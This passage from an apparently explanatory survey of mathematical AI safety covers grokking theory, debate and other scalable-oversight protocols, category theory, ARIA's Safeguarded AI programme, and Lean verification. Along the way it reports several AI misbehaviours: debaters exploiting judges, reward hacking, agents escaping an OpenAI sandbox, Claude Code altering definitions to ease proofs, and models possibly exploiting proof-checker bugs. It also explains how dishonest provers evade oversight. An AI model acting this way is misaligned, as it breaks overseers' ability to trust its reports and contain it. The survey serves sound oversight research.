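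Kumar and colleagues found that multiplying the network's output by a larger constant lengthened the delay before it generalized, and that a small enough constant removed the delay. The same adjustment removed grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as the result of a badly initialized lazy set-up, which engineers can fix at the start. Kumar and colleagues' networks had no weight decay and their weights grew, contrary to earlier theories that weight decay causes grokking by shrinking the weights.

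Weight decay can still cause a delay of its own. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that fits the data, then a slow phase in which the weights drift among solutions with zero loss. For example, suppose the two-weight coin network starts at (1.5, 0.5) with learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay of strength 0.001. Within ten steps it is close to (1, 0), which means "go to the coin", and the error is below 1%. Weight decay then pulls the weights towards (0.5, 0.5), but takes 10,000 steps to shrink the gap between the two weights to 37% of its size. Over those steps, the network's behaviour on levels with a moved coin changes, while the training loss barely moves.

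Grokking doesn't always require feature learning, because *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay and fixed features. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear. The simplest explanation is that several slow processes can produce the same delay in generalization, so a researcher who sees this delay has to find out which process is responsible.

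### Predicting which goal a network learns

Levine states goal misgeneralization as a mathematical problem, using a one-dimensional version of the coin game. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, and the coin's position is random in a small fraction of episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network goes right when the coin is on the left.

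For linear policies, the answer depends on how the designers encode the inputs. Suppose the coin is always on the right in training. One input is 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and the other is a constant c that marks the right-hand end. Every gradient step adds a multiple of (1, c) to the weights. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and their starting values eventually stop mattering. When the coin moves to the left, the output has the sign of c² − 1, so the agent goes right if c is above 1 and goes to the coin if c is below 1. Levine notes that the standard infinite-width limits give the same answer under certain assumptions about convergence.

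Rich training is harder to predict. Let c = 2, and replace each weight with a product of two equal weights, as in the deep linear network. Each product then grows in proportion to its own size. If both products start at 0.001, then when the training output reaches 1, the right-hand end contributes 0.98 of it and the coin 0.02. If the coin's product starts at 0.1, the coin contributes 0.85, and the agent goes to the coin. Further training eventually makes the agent go right, but only after the loss has fallen to about 0.00005. A theorem about the end of training could therefore give the wrong prediction if engineers stop training earlier. For Levine's nonlinear network, the question is open even with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves in training.

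### How far the theory reaches

Some predictions do hold in realistic networks. The sharpness of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. When researchers trained three kinds of image classifier, using the full dataset at each step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can now explain much of why it stops rising. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, unlike training one from scratch, is nearly lazy. The tangent kernel might then estimate how training on one example affects behaviour on another, which would be useful because developers do much of their safety training during fine-tuning.

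Test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues also have no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data. They concede that the objects theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. They liken their field to physics and interpretability to biology. The theory's predictions mostly concern averages, whereas a safety case may depend on one rare input.

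### The probability and physics each tool needs

| Tool | To read the papers | To extend them |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | Linear regression, eigenvectors, the central limit theorem | Gaussian processes, concentration inequalities |
| Rich regime and μP | The law of large numbers, counting powers of the width | Mean-field limits, stochastic differential equations |
| Deep linear networks | Singular value decomposition, simple differential equations | Dynamical systems near saddle points |
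| Random matrices | Covariance and eigenvalues | Complex analysis, free probability |
| Statistical mechanics | The Boltzmann distribution, order parameters, one worked replica calculation | Spin-glass theory, and rigorous probability to prove its results |

A physics degree helps only with the last row. Simon and colleagues ask newcomers for undergraduate mathematics and familiarity with deep learning, and advise them to include experiments in every paper. A reader can simulate the two-pattern linear network and check the times 3.45 and 6.21 in a few lines of code, then add a ReLU to see how much of the staircase remains.

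## Complexity theory and cryptography in scalable oversight

No theory yet predicts which goal a network will learn, so developers rely on feedback. A judge evaluates what the system does, and training rewards what the judge approves. This fails when the judge can't tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the study of how judges can supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a version of this problem in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a strong, untrusted prover.

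### What a weak verifier can check

Computability theory shows that no program solves the halting problem, however long it runs. Complexity theory sorts the solvable problems by the time or memory they need. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, an exam timetable without clashes may be very hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a turn limit. P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that all three differ,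 but nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE.

A judge who only checks witnesses can supervise work in NP, and one who also asks questions can supervise more. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind judge that two socks have different colours. The judge hides the socks, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the socks are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and if the judge repeats the test 20 times, the chance that every guess is right is less than one in a million. This exchange is an example of an interactive proof, and Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

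Shamir's method needs an explicit mathematical description of the computation. In alignment, some steps are human judgements, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, and nobody has code for those. Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and Shamir's theorem can fail for computations that consult one. If an answer depends on a million judgements, and a single error would reverse it, the prover can lie about any one of them, so the judge has to check them all.

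### Debate and the bisection protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding a second prover who wins by exposing the first one's lies. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave more true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might suggest Alaska and Bob might suggest Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but strong debaters will have picked the one that matters most.

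Their theorem states that optimal debate decides any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. The proof relies on the fact that every such problem can be written as

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question, the number of moves is polynomial and H is a polynomial-time check. Alice chooses the moves after each ∃ ("there exists") and Bob those after each ∀ ("for all"). If the statement is true, Alice always has a move that keeps it true, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob always has a move that keeps it false. Under perfect play, the judge therefore only has to compute H at the end.

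Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 exchanges, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half contains an error at every stage, so Bob can always pick one that does. If her claim is true and she reports the midpoints honestly, neither half ever contains an error for Bob to find.

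A debate about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would take only 1,000 exchanges, but no real debater could run the computation to find out which half is wrong. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and consider it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

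### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described a more specific failure in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes of about 1,000 bits each. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that her claim about one of the halves is false, but not which one. If he guesses a half, Alice splits it in two and makes the same argument again, so he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row.

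The same example illustrates a reduction, which turns a method for one problem into a method for another. If the second problem is hard, the first must be too. Anyone who could always pick the false half would find a factor of x after about 1,000 choices, so refuting Alice is at least as hard as factoring x. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so treating it as hard is a hardness assumption. The assumption is widely used because the RSA encryption system depends on it.

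### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the honest debater to be able to win in polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. Alice can't use her argument about primes here, because writing it out would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines.

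The drawback is that Alice must be able to write a complete argument that a patient human could check line by line. The original version of debate was attractive partly because it avoided this requirement.

A second protocol allows for people who disagree with one another. Suppose Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one, claiming that three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the result with her figure. Small errors in such figures can compound. If a conclusion requires 100 favourable judgements, lowering the probability of each from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of the conclusion to 0.37. The protocol therefore assumes a limit, K, on how much the computation can magnify errors in the judgements, and the number of judgements grows as K². For a given K, that number is constant but large. With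 K = 1, the protocol as written polls raters about 20 million times to settle one objection. The Lean formalization of the theorem uses different constants.

### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

In the 2025 protocol, Alice still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice's reward increases with the size of the error she identifies.

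Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so she earns almost no reward.

The main guarantee for honest provers assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she might raise and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for a fixed number ρ. For example, suppose a claim holds if most studies support it. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 support it, a single mistake overturns the claim, so ρ is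 50.

Under these assumptions, an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward below that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, but that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guaranteed reward, which training has to detect, is also tiny: about one four-millionth with ρ = 4 and ten levels. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which sacrifices usefulness for safety. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

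*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most studies support her, and says that two-thirds do. She must be lying about at least a quarter of those, so Bob's random pick from them catches a lie with probability at least 1/4. Over five levels, his chance is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions catch her 95% of the time. With 99 studies or subclaims at each level, a full check would cover about 9.5 billion.

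Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least about ρᵈ queries. Further progress will therefore require assumptions about the structure of human judgement.

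### What cryptography contributes

Debate also assumes two equally capable systems, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, return to a single prover. Other researchers have proved that this can't work for every computation that consults an oracle, but it can work for robust ones, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's judgements change. For example, if a prover must falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change a result, 500 random checks have less than a 0.7% chance of missing all the false ones.

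A dishonest prover might wait to see which judgements the judge checks and then invent the others. Cryptographers prevent this with a commitment, in which the prover first sends a short fingerprint of its whole list of answers. Changing an answer later would require finding two lists with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for a prover with limited computing power. The guarantee therefore holds only against such provers. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more from the judge.

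Cryptographers also prove that some goals can't be achieved. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a prover can convince an overseer while keeping its evidence secret. It extends an impossibility result for single-prover protocols to debates with an efficient honest opponent, by showing that such a debate can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard hardness assumptions, some hidden behaviour in a trained network can't be found efficiently by inspection, even by somebody who can read all its weights.

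### Tests with real judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two search programs argue about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Later results with language models are mixed. On code and logic tasks that a program can grade, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for its answer unopposed. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The long exchanges that give debate its theoretical power may matter only on harder tasks.

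Other experiments use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate before a fixed, weaker AI judge made them less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than standard training on AI feedback did. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge, and an analysis showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The paper's own result, stated in its title, suggests that weak AI judges are poor substitutes for people.

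### Worst cases and ordinary questions

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some instances, but the instances people care about may still be easy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a hard problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. They therefore argue that oversight theory should be about learning.

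This objection is strong against measuring debate by the size of PSPACE, but weaker against worst-case assumptions about the debaters. A dishonest debater can look for the hardest decomposition of an easy question, as Alice did with the primes, rather than pick its arguments at random.

Resolution, a new alignment non-profit, points out that safe equilibria are useless if practical training can't reach them. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a judge's errors can multiply a learner's mistakes. In some tasks that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, every learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long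 run.

### Reductions and protocol proofs

Newcomers need the complexity half of a first course in the theory of computation, and some probability. They should be able to write a reduction in the right direction, such as the one from factoring to refuting Alice. They should also be able to read a protocol proof, which usually shows completeness (an honest prover with a true claim wins against any opponent) and soundness (a false claim loses whatever the prover does).

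Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give a good first proof in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit with 2²⁰ logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit address, its output and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. They use the same idea to show that, for inputs of n bits, debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the judge reads on the order of log n bits.

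Extending the results takes more specialized knowledge. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate turned out to be fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known from the study of Boolean functions. Bob's strategy in that protocol comes from online convex optimization. Some open questions are also much harder than they look. For example, proving that a judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some explicit problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is about 5n.

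## Category theory, type theory and proof assistants

A proof assistant checks every step of an argument, whereas the judge in a debate reads only a few bits of it and relies on an opponent to point out the right ones. But somebody must first write the argument, its assumptions and its conclusion in a formal language. For an AI system that runs part of the physical world, this means describing machines, people and software in compatible terms, and combining guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. Some researchers think category theory is the right language for this.

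### A category of guarantees

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose into an arrow from A to C. Composition is associative, so (h ∘ g) ∘ f = h ∘ (g ∘ f). Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

Suppose an electricity company builds a control system from two parts. A forecaster turns a temperature reading into a prediction of demand, and a scheduler turns the prediction into orders that set the grid's frequency. In category theory terms, the objects are the kinds of signal (temperature, demand and frequency), and the arrows are the components. If the reading is off by at most e degrees, the forecast is off by at most 20e + 10 megawatts. If the forecast is off by at most d megawatts, the frequency strays by at most 0.002d + 0.01 hertz. Substituting the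 first bound into the second shows that the frequency strays by at most 0.04e + 0.03 hertz, or 0.07 hertz when the reading is one degree off.

The bounds form a category too, with the same objects and with rules like "at most 20e + 10" as arrows. A functor is a map between categories that preserves identities and composition. A functor F from components to bounds would satisfy

F(scheduler ∘ forecaster) = F(scheduler) ∘ F(forecaster),

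so engineers could certify each part once and reuse the result. With the tightest possible bounds, this equation can fail. If the forecaster errs most at noon and the scheduler is most sensitive at night, the real system does better than 0.07 hertz. The combined bound is still valid, but pessimistic.

Loops are harder. Suppose two neighbouring grids disturb each other, and their disturbances x and y satisfy

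next x ≤ 0.5y + 1, next y ≤ 0.8x + 1.

Each guarantee assumes that the other grid stays within its limit, but the argument isn't circular because each step relies only on the one before it. If x is at most 2.5 and y at most 3 now, the same limits hold at the next step, since 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5 and 0.8 × 2.5 + 1 = 3. By induction, they hold at every later step. If the 0.5 were a 2, the disturbances could grow without limit.

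Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and it doesn't require category theory. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta develop it for networks of linear systems in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020), and note that finding suitable limits is much harder than using given ones. Capucci and Myers use category theory in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). The value of a Lyapunov function falls along every path the system can take, which shows that the system is stable.

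### Cartesian frames and open games

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 to describe agents without fixing their inputs and outputs in advance. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world a·e resulting from each agent option a and environment option e. A set S of worlds is controllable if one of the agent's options guarantees a world in S and another guarantees a world outside it. S is observable if, for any agent options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ otherwise. For example, a guard who sees visitors coming can open the gate only for them, so the guard observes the visit and controls the gate.

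No agent can both control and observe the same S. An agent that controls S has an option a₀ that guarantees a world outside S and an option a₁ that guarantees a world inside it. If the agent could also observe S, it would have a combined option whose result matches a₀'s if it is inside S and a₁'s if it is outside. But a₀'s result is always outside S and a₁'s is always inside, so the combined option has no possible result.

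This proof uses only sets and functions. Category theory is more useful in Garrabrant's definition of a subagent, under which C is a subagent of D if every arrow from C to a certain fixed frame factors through D. It follows in one line that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. Garrabrant also gives an equivalent definition without arrows, so category theory shortens the proof but isn't essential to it.

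Open games, which Jules Hedges and colleagues developed, model decisions whose value depends on what happens later. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay in advance, after which a seller's agent decides whether to ship. The buyer's best move depends on what the seller will do, so an open game has connections that carry moves forwards and payoffs backwards. Modellers can join such games or replace one part, and software can assemble the equilibrium conditions. For ordinary finite games, the equilibria are ones that standard game theory already defines, so the gain so far is in making models easier to assemble and change.

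### The dispute over applied category theory

The advocates mostly claim better modelling, not new theorems. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026), the mathematical physicist John Baez points out that ordinary software stores "35" without recording whether it means dollars, people or doses of a drug. Baez and others built StockFlow, a package that lets specialists model different aspects of an epidemic and join the results. Epidemiologists haven't widely adopted it.

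Some of the sceptics are category theorists. On the Category Theory Zulip (2024), a discussion forum, Cole Comfort predicted that most research in category theory would have no concrete value for a very long time. Baez replied that applied category theorists are already using the tools to build things such as epidemiology software. But Wolchover reports that they have made no headway in climate science, where existing models work well enough. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who works on the approach, says that when he offers people a more principled model, they ask how long it will take.

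In alignment, the record supports the sceptics on theorems but doesn't settle the argument about modelling. That depends on whether category theory helps people combine models from different fields more easily and safely, which only large projects can test.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would release an AI system only with a proof that its chance of unsafe behaviour was below a set limit. He wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to convince governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside such safeguards.

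In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the programme's machine-learning part just before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round on physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

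Ammann's thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, redirects the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and instead has the more modest political aim of making society more resilient.

The programme kept category theory through these changes. Ammann describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet, because circuits, graphs and many modelling languages are all diagrams in the categorical sense. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. The programme ends in late 2027. A good result would be a verified system whose proof reuses guarantees that separate teams wrote in different modelling languages.

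### Types and how Lean checks a proof

In type theory, every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type of natural numbers, and a function of type A → B turns anything of type A into something of type B. Proof assistants such as Lean treat a proposition as the type of its proofs. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "P implies Q" is a function from proofs of P to proofs of Q. A proof of "every n has property P" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n). The function's output type depends on n, so logicians call the system dependent type theory.

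Let P be "the temperature reading is within one degree", Q "the forecast is within 30 megawatts" and R "the frequency is within 0.07 hertz". This Lean theorem combines the two guarantees:

```
theorem grid_ok (P Q R : Prop)
    (forecast : P → Q) (schedule : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => schedule (forecast p)
```

The first two lines state the theorem, and the last one is the proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof, works through this one from the inside out. Since p has type P, `forecast p` has type Q, and `schedule (forecast p)` has type R. The whole function therefore has type P → R, as the statement requires. If the proof used `forecast (schedule p)` instead, the kernel would reject it, because `schedule` needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

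The kernel hasn't checked that the forecaster works, because `forecast` and `schedule` are hypotheses. Real papers use such hypotheses too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports Lean proofs of all its main results with no added axioms, but it assumes the statistical claims that some of those results depend on. The paper marks these results in a table, but a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" would miss the assumptions.

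The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix within an hour of the formal report. Six days before that release, the developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An OpenAI researcher later used internal models to find one more, according to Lean's release notes. In that case, the kernel had stored the results of equality checks and combined them in a way that let a crafted input prove a contradiction.

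Accidental errors rarely trigger such bugs, but an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might look for them. Independent checkers help, since a false proof has to pass all of them, but they aren't a complete defence. Lean (2026) notes that Kumar combined the kernel's bug with an unrelated bug in nanoda, a separate checker.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names three components for a safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

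Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's backup battery. In the world model, the charge rises by one unit each hour with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3, independently of other hours. The specification is that the probability of ever reaching zero must be below 0.0001. For the proof, give a charge of k units the score V(k) = 2⁻ᵏ. The expected score one hour later is

(2/3) × 2^(−k−1) + (1/3) × 2^(−k+1) = 2^(−k),

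so the score never rises on average. An empty battery has a score of 1. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value, so a battery that starts with 14 units runs out with probability at most 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006.

Finding such a score, called a certificate, may take a long search, but checking this one takes one line of algebra. Advocates rely on this difference. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can require even an inscrutable AI system to prove that its recommendations are safe, and can check the proofs without trusting the system.

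In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain why tests can't replace such a proof. "This program has an exploit" is a Σ₁ statement, which a single example can prove. "This program has no exploit" is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every input, so no finite list of passed tests proves it when there are infinitely many inputs. They prove that a better AI attacker doesn't remove the problem, because any automated search that always stops must miss exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, or it would solve the halting problem. This limit applies to arbitrary programs, but engineers can write theirs in a style that makes proofs easy, and they often accept a small measured risk instead of certainty.

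### Objections and replies

The specification may be wrong. Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that cuts off a hospital's power could violate this specification, but one that ignores a coming blackout satisfies it. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how affected groups should agree on acceptable risks. These tools can expose mistakes, but no proof can show that a specification includes everything people care about.

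The world model may also be wrong, even though the algebra is correct. If the battery charges with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, it runs out with probability (0.4/0.6)¹⁴, or about 0.34%, which is 34 times the limit. The model also ignores the battery's maximum charge. With any maximum, a long enough run of bad hours eventually empties the battery, although this may take an extremely long time.

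One reply is to prove the guarantee for a whole set of models, like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism. Another is to compare the model with incoming observations and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree, which helps only if the monitor detects the problem in time. Ammann includes this arrangement among the programme's targets.

Software has an advantage here, because people define much of its environment. Ammann cites an American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. By contrast, Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026 by chaining unknown vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The obstacle for software has been the effort of proof, which has scaled badly with the size of the system.

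The last objection is that neural networks are too large to verify. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) concedes that verifying a fully general AI system may be impossible, but notes that formal methods already apply to some networks with over 100 million weights. Such results usually cover narrow properties, such as whether small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Advocates answer that nobody has to verify the general system if it writes ordinary software with a proof attached. Steve Omohundro wants AI systems to produce infrastructure that attackers of a specified kind provably can't break. This approach could secure a firewall or a power station's controls, but it wouldn't show that an AI system gives honest advice, because nobody has a specification for honest advice.

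### Proofs about trained networks

Some researchers try to prove things about networks directly. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, then looked for proofs of their accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This can't be done for a language model, which has too many possible prompts to check.

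A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. For example, it might show that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, then bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length. Interpretability researchers can therefore use proof length to test whether they have understood a network.

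The difficulty is in bounding what the explanation leaves out. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1, and the explanation omits 1,000 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the terms typically add up to about 0.3. A proof can't assume this, so it must either check the combinations, which makes it long, or allow for a total of 10, which makes the bound vacuous (it guarantees nothing). Depth makes this worse. If each of ten layers could triple an error, the proof must allow for growth by a factor of 59,049.

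The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, responds by no longer requiring certainty. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. In the example, assuming independence gives a probability of about 0.08% that the omitted terms overturn the answer. The estimate changes if somebody then shows that one hidden feature sets all the signs.

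New facts can raise or lower a heuristic estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid. Someone could therefore mislead people by mentioning only the connections that make a system look safe. ARC doesn't yet have a general method that accepts any argument and revises its estimate sensibly.

The experimental results are modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both worked on the problem at ARC, tried to estimate how often small transformers produce outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. Extrapolating from the network's activations, the approach closer to ARC's ideal, beat plain sampling. Searching for inputs likely to cause the output, and then correcting for the search, did better still. ARC has since concentrated on matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute. Its 2026 collection of test cases, AlgZoo, consists of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights.

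### The Atlas, and who checks the statements

Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety. According to Levine, it also includes verdicts on proposed solutions to his open problems. Two other projects have similar names. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a workspace for people and AI systems to formalize mathematics together. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), Rammal, Patel and colleagues use thousands of AI agents to translate textbooks into a Lean library called ATLAS.

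Models can now write many such proofs. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* had reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 720 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean formalizations. Kang and Kim point out that the release's catalogue lists the review status of the formalizations as unchecked. Lean's kernel can check a proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

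Small details of a definition can make a statement worthless. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If somebody formalizes "harm stays within budget" as `budget - harm ≥ 0`, with both quantities as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof of this for any amount of harm.

AI systems can also introduce such errors. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project proposal, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally changed definitions to simplify a proof. As a safeguard, it proposes that people write the statements and leave the proofs to AI. This works best when statements are short and proofs are long. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release where a reader has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

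*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for protocols that keep copies of a database consistent. Experts choose the safety properties, and an agent writes the Lean model and the proof. Its agents found that one published protocol could let two copies execute conflicting commands in opposite orders. Because the agent writes the model, somebody has to compare it with the original protocol. Groupe Calcul (2026) sets the same standard for textbooks. The code must compile, and an outside expert or AI judge must find it faithful to the text.

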